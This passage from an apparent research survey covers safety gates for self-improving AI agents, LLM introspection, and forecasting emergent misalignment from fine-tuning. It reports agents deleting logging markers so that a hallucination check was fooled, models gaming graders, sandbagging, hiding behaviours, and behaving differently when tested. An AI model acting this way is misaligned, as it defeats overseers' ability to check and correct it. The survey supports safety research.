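Such a gate will miss infinitely many real improvements. A program could work through all possible proofs and list every pair of programs that the gate would accept. But no program can list exactly the pairs in which q is better than p, because it would have to recognize every p that scores 0 by running forever. If the gate missed only finitely many of these pairs, a program could add them to the list of accepted pairs and so produce the list that no program can produce.

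Missing an improvement may do little harm. If a cautious gate rejects the candidate that is good only if rejected, the current program keeps running. Soundness also extends to a series of changes, because if every accepted change raises the true score, the score cannot drift downward as it did with the 10 tasks.

A test that relies on statistical evidence will sometimes accept a harmful change, and over a long series of changes these errors add up. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) requires that the expected number of harmful changes accepted stay bounded over all updates while the test keeps accepting improvements. These aims conflict if good and harmful changes can look alike. Suppose no test result is more than 20 times as common among good changes as among harmful ones. Then, under any acceptance rule, a good change is at most 20 times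 as likely to be accepted as a harmful one. If half of all proposals are harmful and the developers can tolerate an expected 0.1 harmful acceptances over the system's whole life, they can expect the test to accept at most two good changes in that time.

*Empirical Validation of the Classification-Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (2026) tested 18 versions of gates that classify changes as safe or unsafe, and none met both requirements. It recommends verifying changes instead, which again means some safe changes will fail to qualify.

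### When a better score makes learning harder

An agent can also damage its ability to learn by making changes that improve its score. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) call this the utility-learning tension in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*. A learning program chooses a rule from a family of rules because the rule fits the examples the program has seen. If the family is flexible enough to fit any examples, a good fit is no evidence that the rule will work on new cases. The usual measure of this flexibility is the VC dimension, the largest number of examples for which the family can match every possible assignment of yes-or-no labels.

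Suppose an agent sorts numbers between −1 and 1 into two classes by whether a polynomial is positive or negative at each number. A polynomial of degree d can change sign up to d times, so polynomials of that degree can match any labels on d + 1 numbers. With 20 examples, a polynomial of degree 19 can fit perfectly even if the labels are random. An agent that raises the degree whenever this improves its fit may therefore end up with a perfect score on its examples and no ability to classify new numbers.

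Wang and colleagues prove that an agent is guaranteed to learn from enough examples, whatever process generates them, if and only if the set of all rules it could ever reach through its own changes has a finite VC dimension. A union of many simple families of rules can be very flexible, so limiting each family separately is not enough.

Their proposed safeguard is a rule with two gates:

- **Validation:** the error rate on a separate set of examples must fall by at least 2ε + τ.
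- **Capacity:** the new family must lie within a collection of rules, fixed in advance, whose VC dimension is at most K.

Here τ is the smallest real improvement worth accepting, and ε is the most that a measured error rate is likely to differ from the true one. Up to a constant factor, ε is √((K + log(1/δ))/n), where n is the number of validation examples and δ is the chance of exceeding this margin. If ε is 0.03 and τ is 0.02, a change must reduce the measured error by at least 0.08, such as from 0.30 to 0.22. If both measurements are within ε of the true error, the true error falls from at least 0.27 to at most 0.25, an improvement of at least 0.02. Because every accepted change must improve the true error by this much, an agent that starts with a true error of 0.30 can make at most 10 changes if no rule in the collection can get below 0.10.

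The Darwin Gödel Machine has no such margin. Its best agent solved 38 percent of the 50 Polyglot tasks used in the search, but only 30.7 percent of the full benchmark. The original agent scored about 14 percent on both, so the 50 tasks do not seem to have been easier. At least part of the difference probably comes from choosing the best of many agents on a small set of tasks, which favors agents that were lucky on those tasks.

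Wang and colleagues' guarantee assumes that all the examples come from the same unchanging source. It also requires a reliable upper limit on flexibility, which is hard to calculate for an agent that can add tools, memory and code. Large neural networks often work well on new cases even when this kind of theory offers no guarantee. Wang and colleagues agree, but argue that an agent that can keep expanding its own family of rules should not count on working well without one.

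The agent must also be unable to weaken the gates. If it gains from greater flexibility, it has a reason to raise the limit K. One could require every change to a gate to pass another gate, but that second gate would need protection too. Wang and colleagues do not claim to have solved this problem.

Protecting a test's code may not be enough, as a side experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine showed. Its language model sometimes made up results from tools it had not run. The system logged special markers whenever a tool ran, so markers in the model's own text meant that it was imitating a result. Zhang and colleagues scored agents on whether they avoided this and hid the checking code from them. After only two changes, one line of agents reached the perfect score of 2.0 by removing the markers from the logs, despite instructions to leave them alone. The model could still invent results, but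 the check no longer detected them. Another agent reduced the problem without cheating and scored 1.67, so a gate based on the score would have favored the agent that cheated.

### Can forecasts save trials?

Testing every candidate is slow. A single run of the Darwin Gödel Machine on SWE-bench took about two weeks. An agent could save much of this time if a language model could predict which changes were worth testing.

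In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) had three models propose and carry out 288 changes to programs for eight machine learning tasks, such as recognizing dog breeds and predicting taxi fares. They asked for improvements in half the cases and for plausible changes that would worsen the score in the other half. Five models then predicted each new score from the task, the current code and score, and the proposed change. Excluding failed runs and unusable answers left 269 changes. The table's last column compares predicted with actual changes, so a value below 1 means the model underestimated large effects.

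| Model | Variance explained | Direction correct | Predicted size relative to actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 49% | 82% | 0.61 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41% | 78% | 0.57 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 38% | 76% | 0.56 |
| GLM-5.3 | 18% | 72% | 0.25 |
| Kimi K3 | 13% | 69% | 0.21 |

Bansal and colleagues estimate that choosing the idea Opus 5.5 ranks highest would on average achieve about 70 percent of the gain from the best idea, with both gains measured from the average idea. But Opus 5.5's accuracy varied a lot between tasks. It explained 94 percent of the variance on one task and 39 percent on another.

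The study also tested whether models favor their own ideas, a bias that would matter to an agent judging its own proposals. The three models that had written the ideas were no more optimistic about their own than about the others'. The average difference was 0.01 standard deviations, indistinguishable from zero. But the ideas concerned separate, mostly small programs, and a model asked to judge a change to itself might be less impartial.

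In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) showed forecasters the first 20 percent of each of 682 real training runs, along with its settings, description and code, and asked them to predict the rest. The skill score is 0 for a forecast that repeats the last observed value and 1 for a perfect forecast. On the smooth curves of a model's falling error during training, the best language model scored 0.66 and the best curve-fitting method scored 0.62. On the noisier reward curves of reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards for its actions, the corresponding scores were 0.43 and 0.13.

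The language models did best when a description contained information that the early curve could not. Zhao and colleagues trained 72 small models, half of them with a code change that took effect only after the observed part of the run. Given a description of the change, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 correctly predicted which run would end better in all 36 pairs. Picking whichever run was ahead at the time of the prediction was right in 46 percent of pairs.

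To see how much computing this could save, Zhao and colleagues replayed two groups of initial training runs. In each set of runs, they continued only the one that GPT-5.6 Sol predicted would end best. On average, its final result fell short of the best by no more than 1 percent of the range between best and worst. Matching this by continuing the runs that were ahead at the time would have meant continuing more of them. Compared with that strategy, the forecasts saved 33.5 percent of the training computing in one group and 42.6 percent in the other. The forecasts brought no such benefit for fine-tuning or reinforcement learning.

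None of the methods reliably recognized runs that were going to fail. Shortly before a failure, the best language models rated the failing run as riskier than a healthy one about three times out of four. When the forecasters monitored runs continuously and were allowed one false alarm for every five healthy runs, they caught fewer than half of the failures.

Forecasts like these are safer for choosing which changes to test than for deciding which to accept. If every change still has to pass the test, a bad forecast may cause the agent to miss an improvement, but it can't make the test accept a change it would have rejected. If the forecast replaces the test, nothing catches the forecast's errors before they affect the successor.

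### Testing ability and testing values

All these forecasts and most of the gates concern ability, such as how many tasks a successor solves or how low its error is. An agent's values can get worse while its ability improves, and a gate that measures only task scores would not detect this. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) tested language models before and after they trained on data they had generated themselves. Safety declined in all of them, and in the models tracked over several rounds, it declined a little further with each round. One agent that had avoided phishing websites clicked on them after training.

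Adding tests of behavior helps, but values are harder to test than ability. A successor can behave well in a test without having the values the test is meant to detect, whereas it can solve a problem beyond its ability only by cheating or luck. Suppose the assistant's developers test it on 100 questions whose accurate answers are also the popular ones. A version that values accuracy and an equally able version that values popularity would get the same score. To tell them apart, the developers need questions on which the two values lead to different answers, so they have to know which other values the assistant might have acquired. They could try to forecast this from the training data, but that forecast would need testing too.

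A successor may also recognize the test. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) shows that if an agent can behave differently when it detects signs of testing, good results do not determine its values, because they are equally consistent with any values that produce the same behavior during the test. The proof concerns tests that observe only behavior, so evidence from inside the system could still distinguish between those values.

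Even without deception, a test supports conclusions only about the kinds of situations it includes. If a successor behaves well in 1,000 situations drawn at random from its ordinary work, the developers can be about 95 percent confident that it behaves badly in fewer than 0.3 percent of such situations. They learn little from this result about what it will do the first time it can approve its own successor without anyone checking.

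## How well do language models know their own present behaviour?

Tests cover only some of the situations a model will meet, so developers may want to ask the model how it would behave in the rest. The model also needs to describe its present behaviour accurately when it forecasts the effects of its own training. If the assistant gave 80 accurate answers but estimated that it gave 60, its forecast of 65 after the change would look like an improvement. Its developers could correct the 60 by measuring, but they couldn't check the 65 until they had trained the successor. If a model misdescribes its present behaviour, they have little reason to trust its forecast.

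### Comparing a model with an outside observer

A model can predict its own behaviour correctly without knowing anything about itself. Nearly every model answers 36 when asked for 9 × 4, for example, so any of them could predict the others' answers. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) therefore tested whether a model can predict its own behaviour better than another model can after both have learned from the same record of that behaviour. Privileged access is the philosophical term for a way of knowing one's own mind that nobody else has, such as knowing that one is hungry without watching oneself eat.

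The questions concerned a property of a short answer. For example, the researchers gave a model the beginning of a sentence and asked what the second character of its continuation would be. They didn't ask for the whole continuation, because the model could predict that by writing it. The model had to reply without writing out any reasoning first. The researchers then ran it on the original prompt to find the correct answer.

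They trained each model on 30,000 such questions about itself, and trained a second model on the same questions and answers about the first. Then they tested both on kinds of prompts that neither had seen in training. Llama 70B predicted its own behavior correctly 48.5 percent of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's behavior correctly only 31.8 percent of the time. GPT-4o scored 49.4 percent on itself, and Llama scored 36.6 percent on GPT-4o. Each model predicted itself better than the other model did, so greater general ability can't explain the advantage. Training GPT-4o on more data about Llama didn't help much, since its accuracy levelled off at about 35 percent after 10,000 examples.

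The trained models could also predict, to some degree, how likely their answers were. If, when asked for an animal, a model writes "cat" 60 percent of the time, "bear" 30 percent and "bat" 10 percent, it should predict "a" as the second character 70 percent of the time. Training Llama on its own behavior reduced the average error in its predicted probabilities from 23.0 to 8.7, even though the training examples contained only the most likely answer to each prompt. An outside model with the same training reached only 21.3.

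### When the behavior changes

In a second experiment, Binder and colleagues took the GPT-4o model they had trained to predict its own behavior and changed that behavior by fine-tuning it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This data included no questions about the model's own behavior. On new prompts where its behavior had changed, the model's predictions matched the new behavior 35.4 percent of the time and the old behavior 21.7 percent, so it had not simply memorized a description of the earlier model.

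A model can learn to describe its current behaviour even if some of its training examples describe that behaviour wrongly. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to explain how hints affected its answers to multiple-choice questions, and the training also changed those answers. When at least 70 percent of the training explanations agreed with the model's current behaviour, its own explanations matched its current behaviour better than its original behaviour. When 60 percent or less agreed, its explanations matched neither well.

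### Where the advantage disappears

Binder and colleagues suggest that a model predicts its own behaviour by self-simulation, in which it internally works out how its answer would begin, then identifies the property it was asked about. This would explain why the models failed on longer answers. They did no better than always guessing the most common answer when predicting the length of a response, the main character's name in a story they would write, or whether their film review would be positive.

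Self-simulation might also be too slow or complicated for questions about how a conversation would develop. Llama learned to predict with 74.5 percent accuracy whether it would abandon an answer when a user challenged it. But GPT-4o, trained on Llama's behavior, predicted this with 76.5 percent accuracy. Without that comparison, Llama's accuracy would have looked like self-knowledge because it beat the 50 percent baseline.

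Even an advantage over one outside model may not be enough. According to *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026), Song and colleagues require a model to be more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same computing power or less. They studied whether models can report their sampling temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. A model can sometimes do this after writing a passage, but its success may not reflect knowledge of its own internal settings. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) explains that another model infers the temperature just as well from the same prompt and passage.

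### Descriptions that fit any model

Binder and colleagues asked about single answers, whereas a forecast like the assistant's concerns how often a model does something. Blandfort and Pawar tested whether models know this about themselves, using models from six labs, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5. In nine sets of tests, they measured how often each model did things like lie under pressure or give up a correct answer when a user objected. They then compared several ways of predicting which situations each behaviour would be more common in. The table shows the average correlation between predicted and measured rates.

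| Source of the prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The model on itself, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model on itself, given its results in other situations | 0.19 |
| An outside model, given those same results | 0.28 |
| The model on itself, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model on capable AI agents in general, given the exact test questions | 0.28 |
| Other models on themselves, given the exact test questions, averaged | 0.35 |
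| Other models' measured behavior, averaged | 0.53 |

More information improved the predictions, but asking the model about itself did not. The difference between 0.24 for the model itself and 0.28 for AI agents in general is too small to be reliable. The 0.35 comes from averaging several models' answers, which may help because their errors partly cancel out. A fairer comparison takes one model's answers at a time. On average, these had a correlation of 0.27 with that model's own behaviour and 0.25 with other models' behaviour.

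On some tests, such as those of which school subjects they found hard, the models behaved too similarly for self-knowledge to matter. But they differed greatly on two sets of tests of whether models follow policies while working as agents. On those sets, models given the exact questions did better when asked about themselves (0.11 and 0.22) than about AI agents in general (−0.09 and 0.02). However, the average of other models' answers about themselves did at least as well as a model's own answers on the first set and about equally well on the second.

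Asking models about "you" instead of a generic AI agent had one clear effect. On tests where a high rate is harmful, models given only a description predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves. Larger models were not reliably better at describing themselves, and the most advanced models' predictions fitted smaller models' behaviour about as well as their own. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that a model's statement about what it would do mostly reflects a theory of AI assistants in general, biased in the model's favour.

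### Would an edit change the answer?

Asking a model how it would respond to a slightly different prompt is closer to asking how it would respond to training, since both concern the effect of a change. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) includes several such questions among nine types of question about a model's own behavior. In one case, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both solved a mathematics problem whose answer was 623. After the researchers added a short misleading statement, GPT-5.5 answered 622 in nine of ten attempts and Gemini did so in all ten. When asked whether the statement would change their answers, both models predicted that it would not.

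Accuracy on such questions can be misleading. If edits change a model's answer only 5 percent of the time, the model can be right 95 percent of the time by always predicting no change. Zeng and colleagues therefore scored models by how much their predictions improved on the best guess that ignores the particular example. By this measure, the models had some skill, but they made systematic errors. Claude Opus 4.7, for instance, estimated a 92 percent chance that a program it wrote would use one of a list of built-in functions, but only one of its five attempts did. The model had mentioned the alternative it used in the other four, but treated it as rare.

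Reinforcement learning raised the average score in three families of models, with some improvement on types of question left out of training. But models didn't consistently predict themselves better than other models could. After training, Qwen could explain Llama's behaviour better than Llama could, though Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B had an advantage on their own behaviour for one type of question. Zeng and colleagues conclude that the gains are not direct evidence of privileged access.

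The edits in that study mostly came from a prepared list. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, instead looked for unexpected behavior in responses to real users' prompts and ran experiments to find its causes. For example, Gemma-3-27B made mistakes about a function called randomNum(max, min), which multiplies a random number by its first input, rounds down and adds the second. With inputs of 10 and 2, the function returns values from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9. Gemma made errors like this in 26 of 30 responses, but in only one of 30 when the researchers renamed the inputs a and b, so the original names had caused most of the errors.

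Karvonen and colleagues trained models on thousands of results like this one. Each model saw its own response and had to predict whether a given edit would change the behavior. Training also improved predictions on prompts from a different source and on questions with planted hints, neither of which was used in training. But the trained models performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, which had no special knowledge of them and only read the same conversation. The researchers also trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on each other's behavior, and each model predicted the other's behavior as well as the other predicted its own.

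### Finding one's own tipping point

A model might correctly predict what it would do in a given case but not how much the case would have to change before it did something else. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues tested this in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025). They had seven models judge whether a person earned more than $50,000, based only on age and education. They ran each model on all 1,920 combinations of the two, so they knew exactly where its judgment switched. They then asked each model to change a person's details so that it would give the opposite answer.

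The new details produced the opposite answer 97 percent of the time on average, but the changes were often much larger than necessary. In a similar task with house prices, o3 often changed a cheaper house into the largest one possible, with 10,000 square feet and the maximum number of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors. When the researchers asked for the smallest change that would work, the models made changes too small, and the average success rate in the income task fell to 36 percent. No model found the smallest change more than 32 percent of the time in any task.

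The arithmetic was not the main problem, at least for the best models. In a separate test, o3 identified the closest of four alternatives every time. The judgments were also stable except close to the boundary. But Mayne and colleagues read 30 samples of DeepSeek-R1 70B's reasoning and found that the model never tried to predict its own judgment. It often wrote as if some other model would make the decision. Telling it to predict itself raised its success rate only from 21 to 23 percent.

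Mayne and colleagues point out that ordinary training does not reward a model for learning about itself. It rewards predicting text or solving problems, but never predicting what the model would do in a separate conversation.

### Evidence of self-knowledge without training

Some studies still find that models have an advantage in predicting themselves without being trained to do so. *Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) gave models four tasks: predicting a particular word of their own response, predicting their eventual choice in an ethical dilemma, working out which of five similar questions had produced one of their responses, and guessing a secret word from clues they had written earlier. On average, models did better on their own behavior than other models did (p = 0.021, so chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 2 percent of the time).

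This comparison is weaker than Binder and colleagues' because the other models had no training on the behavior they were predicting. They might have done as well if they had first seen enough examples. The task with clues also shows hardly any difference between the models, since all of them guessed more than 90 percent of the words.

The result for ethical dilemmas is more surprising. GPT-5.2 predicted, without writing out any reasoning, what it would choose after reasoning at length. These predictions were closer to its later choices than its immediate answers were. Naphade and colleagues infer that the model has some access to its longer-term behavior. But the request for a prediction may simply have made it consider the dilemma more carefully. They found that such requests spread attention more widely over the text in a smaller model, Qwen3-32B, and suggest that this leads to a broader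 analysis.

In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), one model explained its answer to a question, and another used the explanation to predict the first model's answers to related questions. A model's own explanations helped predict its answers better than explanations by other models, even stronger ones. Part of this advantage may come from the model having seen its own reasoning, but the Gemma 3 models, which do not write out reasoning before answering, also had an advantage.

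### Describing a change that has already happened

A model may also know something about how training has changed it. Jan Betley and colleagues showed in 2025 that models can describe behavior they acquired through fine-tuning, even if no training example described it. If the assistant's developers trained it on popular answers without calling them popular, it might report that it prefers answers users like.

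*Can LLMs Introspect?* describes a stricter version of this test, in which researchers trained models to give randomly chosen weights to the factors in a decision. The models could then report these weights in a separate conversation. Because the weights were random, the models could not infer them from what people usually prefer, and models without this training gave reports almost unrelated to the correct weights. But the training may also have stored a fact such as "I care a lot about price", which the model could repeat without observing how it decides. The report could then become wrong if later training changed the behaviour but not the stored fact.

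Models give similar reports after harmful changes. Emergent misalignment is broad bad behavior that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of flawed examples. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) found that emergently misaligned models rated themselves as much more harmful than they had before the fine-tuning, and that the ratings fell again after further training corrected the behavior. This is weaker evidence than the random weights, because training that makes a model write alarming things in general could also make it write alarming things about itself.

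### Training a model to report what changed

Reports like these are unreliable if researchers simply ask for them. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) therefore trained models to describe how fine-tuning had changed their weights, a method they call diff interpretation tuning. They made 4,760 versions of a model, each trained to bring up a different topic only after a secret code. One version brought up basketball if the user's message began with the right digits, and otherwise answered normally.

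The researchers then trained an adapter, a small set of additional weights that can attach to any of these versions and make it name its hidden topic. They used 4,660 versions for training and the rest for testing. On a 1-to-5 scale of how closely answers matched the real topic, Qwen3-4B scored 4.76 with the adapter and 1.21 without it. The adapter worked without the secret code, and it did almost as well when an invisible character replaced the code as the trigger.

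The adapter for topics did not generalize well to other kinds of training, however. A second adapter learned to summarize the news stories on which a model had trained, and scored 4.22. But the adapter for topics scored only 1.25 on news, and the adapter for news scored 1.22 on topics. When Goel and colleagues trained an adapter to report the secret codes themselves, it got none of 100 right. They suggest that this task is much harder, just as it can be easy to see what a computer program might print but hard to find the input that makes it print that.

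In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) used larger models and more varied behavior, such as downplaying fire risks or adding errors when asked to correct spelling. They tested their adapter on AuditBench, a set of 56 models that have hidden behaviors and were trained not to admit them. An AI investigator with access to the adapter and ten guesses per attempt identified the behavior in 59 percent of attempts, compared with 53 percent for the next-best tool.

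In another test, a model trained to exploit an automated grader's errors reported 16 of its 52 habits with the adapter, compared with only two without it. The adapter never revealed the goal that connected those habits, which was to get high scores from the grader. This goal would be especially important to an agent judging its successor's values.

The adapter also produces reports of behavior that the model doesn't have. On two models that deliberately performed badly on tests, 33 percent of its responses described deliberate poor performance, compared with about 16 percent on models with other hidden behaviors. When Shenoy and colleagues applied it to the original model, many of its reports described behavior from the adapter's training examples.

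Nevertheless, much of the information seems to be present before anyone adds an adapter. In Qwen3-14B, adding a fixed vector to the activations at one layer more than doubled the rate of correct reports. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) similarly found that fine-tuning a very small adapter is enough for a model to be able to describe its new behavior. Shenoy and colleagues do not claim that their adapter makes models introspect in Binder and colleagues' sense, because they did not test whether an outside model could do as well.

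### A report is not a forecast

All these methods describe a change after it has happened, when the successor's weights already contain the results of the training. The GPT-4o model that predicted its new behavior also did so only after researchers had fine-tuned it. To forecast a change, a model would have to work out from its present weights and the training data how its successor would behave.

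A model could be good at describing its present behaviour and bad at forecasting how training will change it, or the reverse. An adapter might detect a hidden fondness for basketball that nobody could have predicted from a description of the training data, yet be useless for forecasting that fondness before the training. A model might also correctly forecast that training on basketball stories will make it mention basketball, because anyone could guess this from the data.

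A model's reports about its own behaviour are still useful to developers who can undo a change. The developers could fine-tune a copy of the assistant, ask the copy what has changed, and delete it if they don't like the answer. This could reveal hidden behaviour that ordinary tests would not trigger. But they would have to train a copy for each change before they could ask about it, and this offers no protection if the training itself does harm or if the copy can prevent its own deletion.

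### Access to oneself or good guesses?

A model that predicts its own behaviour well may have access to facts about itself that others lack, or it may make good guesses about language models in general and apply them to itself. The results of Binder and colleagues on short answers fit the first explanation, and most of the later comparisons fit the second. Two surveys from late 2026 reach similar conclusions. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the results mixed, noting that models' judgments about grammar match their own word probabilities no better than they match those of other models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that privileged access is possible for certain tasks in favourable conditions, but is neither universal nor reliable.

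The two readings may each be right about different questions. Blandfort and Pawar point out that a model has to compute the beginning of its answer to write it, so training can connect that computation to a report. But the model never computes in any single step how often it would give in to pressure across hundreds of conversations, though that frequency follows from its weights as a whole. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that a model predicts itself better than other models can, because it has access to its own learned concepts, but doesn't treat this as evidence that the model is aware of how it processes information.

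This explanation is plausible but does not fit every result. Karvonen and colleagues found no advantage in predicting whether an edit would change an answer, even though that question concerns a single prompt. It may be harder than predicting a second character because the model has to compare two responses, one of which it has not written.

Models have shown little or no advantage over outside models in making most of the forecasts that matter for changing an agent's values. The assistant wants to know how many of its next 100 answers will be accurate, rather than the second character of its next answer. If it can only guess from what it knows about AI systems, its developers could ask another capable model, which might have less reason to flatter the assistant. If it has access to its own tendencies, it should be able to forecast the effects of training better than an outside model given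 the same information.

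## Can a language model forecast what fine-tuning will do to it?

In self-forecasting, a model predicts how training on some data will change its behaviour before it is trained. Such forecasts would be most useful for side effects, which are changes outside the subject of the training data, because developers usually test for the changes they intended. If the assistant's developers train it on popular answers, they will check how popular its answers have become, but they may not think to check whether it has started to hide its mistakes. The best-known side effect is emergent misalignment.

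### A side effect that experts did not predict

Jan Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in 2025. They fine-tuned models such as GPT-4o on examples in which a user asks for help with Python code and the assistant supplies code with security holes without mentioning them. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the trained models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* reports that experts who were asked beforehand what such training would do failed to predict this result.

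Small differences in the training data can change the outcome. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect did not appear after training on secure code or on insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes. Dubiński and colleagues later found that GPT-4.1 behaves badly after training on the educational data if the test question also mentions an educational purpose.

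*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reproduced the effect in two GPT and two Qwen models, and other researchers have produced it by training models on bad medical advice and risky financial advice. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) traces it to patterns inside the model that represent a badly behaved character. On this account, training on insecure code strengthens those patterns, and the model then acts like that character in conversations about other subjects too.

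However, the same data can affect two versions of a model in opposite ways. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) fine-tuned versions of a model saved at different points in its initial training on the same insecure code. Some became more misaligned and others slightly safer. A forecaster that knew only the data would have to make the same forecast for every version, so a model that also knew something about itself could in principle do better.

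### Why not put the examples in the prompt?

One way to imitate fine-tuning with little compute is to put some of the training examples in a model's prompt, add a new question and see how the model answers. This is called in-context learning, and it often gives similar results to fine-tuning when the new question resembles the examples. It is much worse at predicting side effects. Tianyi Qiu and colleagues, who studied self-forecasting in a project for the Anthropic Fellows Program, point out that emergent misalignment appears after fine-tuning but generally not when the examples are only in the prompt.

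One likely reason is that a prompt leaves the model's weights unchanged. After reading twenty insecure programs in a prompt, the model can write another insecure program when asked for code and still answer normally when asked for medical advice. Fine-tuning on the same programs changes weights that the model also uses to give medical advice.

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) cites a paper in which examples in the prompt did produce emergent misalignment. But a developer who tries the examples in a prompt and sees nothing wrong still can't conclude that training on them would be safe.

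### More than 5,000 questions

A forecaster can also read the data and estimate what the training would do, rather than imitate the training. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, September 2026) introduces a benchmark for such forecasts. Each question names a model, a dataset and a failure mode, such as deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) or resisting shutdown. The forecaster gives the probability that fine-tuning the model on the dataset will make that failure mode meaningfully more common. The benchmark has more than 5,000 questions, covering 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 failure modes.

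The datasets are of three kinds:

- Ten have a subtle flaw in one field. In one of these, the assistant praises business plans that rest on false premises. In another, it plays down its programming ability and gives half-finished solutions.
- Six contain correct answers on subjects such as astronomy and law.
- Sixteen come from two public collections of training data. Chen and colleagues mixed flawed examples into ten of these and left the other six clean.

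To measure the actual effects of fine-tuning, the researchers gave each model 200 multiple-choice questions per failure mode, before and after training. Each question has four answers, exactly one of which is misaligned. In one question, a user suggests putting all their savings into high-risk investments, and the sycophantic answer calls the plan spot on. Each model answered every question 20 times.

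A failure mode counts as having emerged only if the results pass two tests:

- **Consistency:** a statistical test compares the model's answers to each question before and after training. The increase across the 200 questions must be larger than chance would produce more than 5 percent of the time.
- **Size:** the average increase must exceed the model's usual drift, which Chen and colleagues measured by training it on the six datasets of correct answers.

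The threshold for size is μ + Kσ, where μ is the average change after the harmless training runs, σ is their standard deviation, and K is a number chosen for each model so that changes from harmless training rarely exceed the threshold. Suppose harmless training raises a model's rate of sycophantic answers by 0.4 percentage points on average, with a standard deviation of 0.3, and K is 2. The threshold is then 1 percentage point. A rise from 3 to 5 percent would count if it was consistent, but a rise from 3 to 3.8 percent would not.

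Multiple-choice answers are a stand-in for how a model behaves in use, and the choice of test can decide whether a forecast looks correct. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90 percent of the data was insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions less than 0.4 percent of the time. But when they asked for answers formatted as Python strings, a model trained on only 20 percent insecure code gave misaligned answers 22.3 percent of the time. A forecast that this training was harmless would be right on the ordinary questions but wrong on the formatted ones. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes a different problem, that two models with similar overall rates of misalignment can misbehave in very different ways. Using 16 separate failure modes avoids this problem.

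Chen and colleagues held back the five strongest models, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1, and nine of the datasets for the final test. Each of its 426 questions pairs one of these models with one of these datasets. A forecaster that learned from the other questions is in the position of a developer who has trained only weaker models and wants to know what new data will do to a stronger one. The failure mode emerged in 95 of the 426 cases (about 22 percent).

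### Two ways to score a forecaster

The main measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen case in which the failure mode emerged received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen case in which it did not. Guessing gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

Suppose a forecaster gives 0.6 and 0.3 to two cases in which the failure emerged, and 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 to three in which it did not. Matching each case in the first group with each in the second makes six pairs. The forecaster ranks all of them correctly except the pair with 0.3 and 0.5, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

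AUROC depends only on the order of the forecasts. If the forecaster halved all five numbers, its AUROC would stay the same, although the forecasts would now be much too low. The Brier score captures this kind of error because it is the average squared difference between the forecasts and the outcomes. A lower score is better. For the five original forecasts, it is (0.4² + 0.7² + 0.5² + 0.2² + 0.1²)/5 = 0.19.

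A Brier score is hard to interpret without a baseline. On the 426 test questions, a forecaster that always answered 50 percent would score 0.25. One that always answered 25 percent, close to the rate in the training questions, would score about 0.17.

### Self-forecasts did no better than guessing

Chen and colleagues gave each forecaster a definition of the failure mode, sample test questions, a description of the model, and the model's rate of misaligned answers before training. Most forecasters also saw 100 examples from the dataset.

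| Forecaster | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The model itself | 0.448 |
| 17 frontier models, prompted directly | 0.48 to 0.65 |
| Inkling, an open model, before training on the task | 0.553 |
| Inkling, trained on past outcomes | 0.682 |
| Average rate for each failure mode, ignoring the data | 0.713 |
| Three frontier models, also shown how weaker models had changed | 0.72 to 0.76 |
| Decomposed forecaster | 0.801 |

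The models forecasting themselves ranked slightly more pairs wrongly than correctly, but this could be due to chance. With 95 cases of one kind and 331 of the other, random guessing would put the share of correctly ranked pairs at least this far from 0.5 about one time in eight, even if the questions were all independent.

The frontier models also did poorly. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, with 0.653. All of them did worse than a simple rule that answers every question about a given failure mode, such as sycophancy, with the average rate at which it had emerged in earlier training runs.

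Inkling improved when it trained on past outcomes alone, but not when it trained on its own written reasoning. For each training question, Chen and colleagues kept Inkling's reasoning only if it led to a reasonably good forecast. Because Inkling tended to forecast low, they kept reasoning for 87 percent of the cases in which nothing emerged but only 34 percent of those in which something did. The training set therefore had too few cases in which something emerged, so the experiment doesn't show that reasoning is useless for this task.

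### How the decomposed forecaster works

The best forecaster splits the problem into four signals, all available before anyone trains the model on the new data:

- **Base rate (α):** how often this failure mode emerged in earlier training runs.
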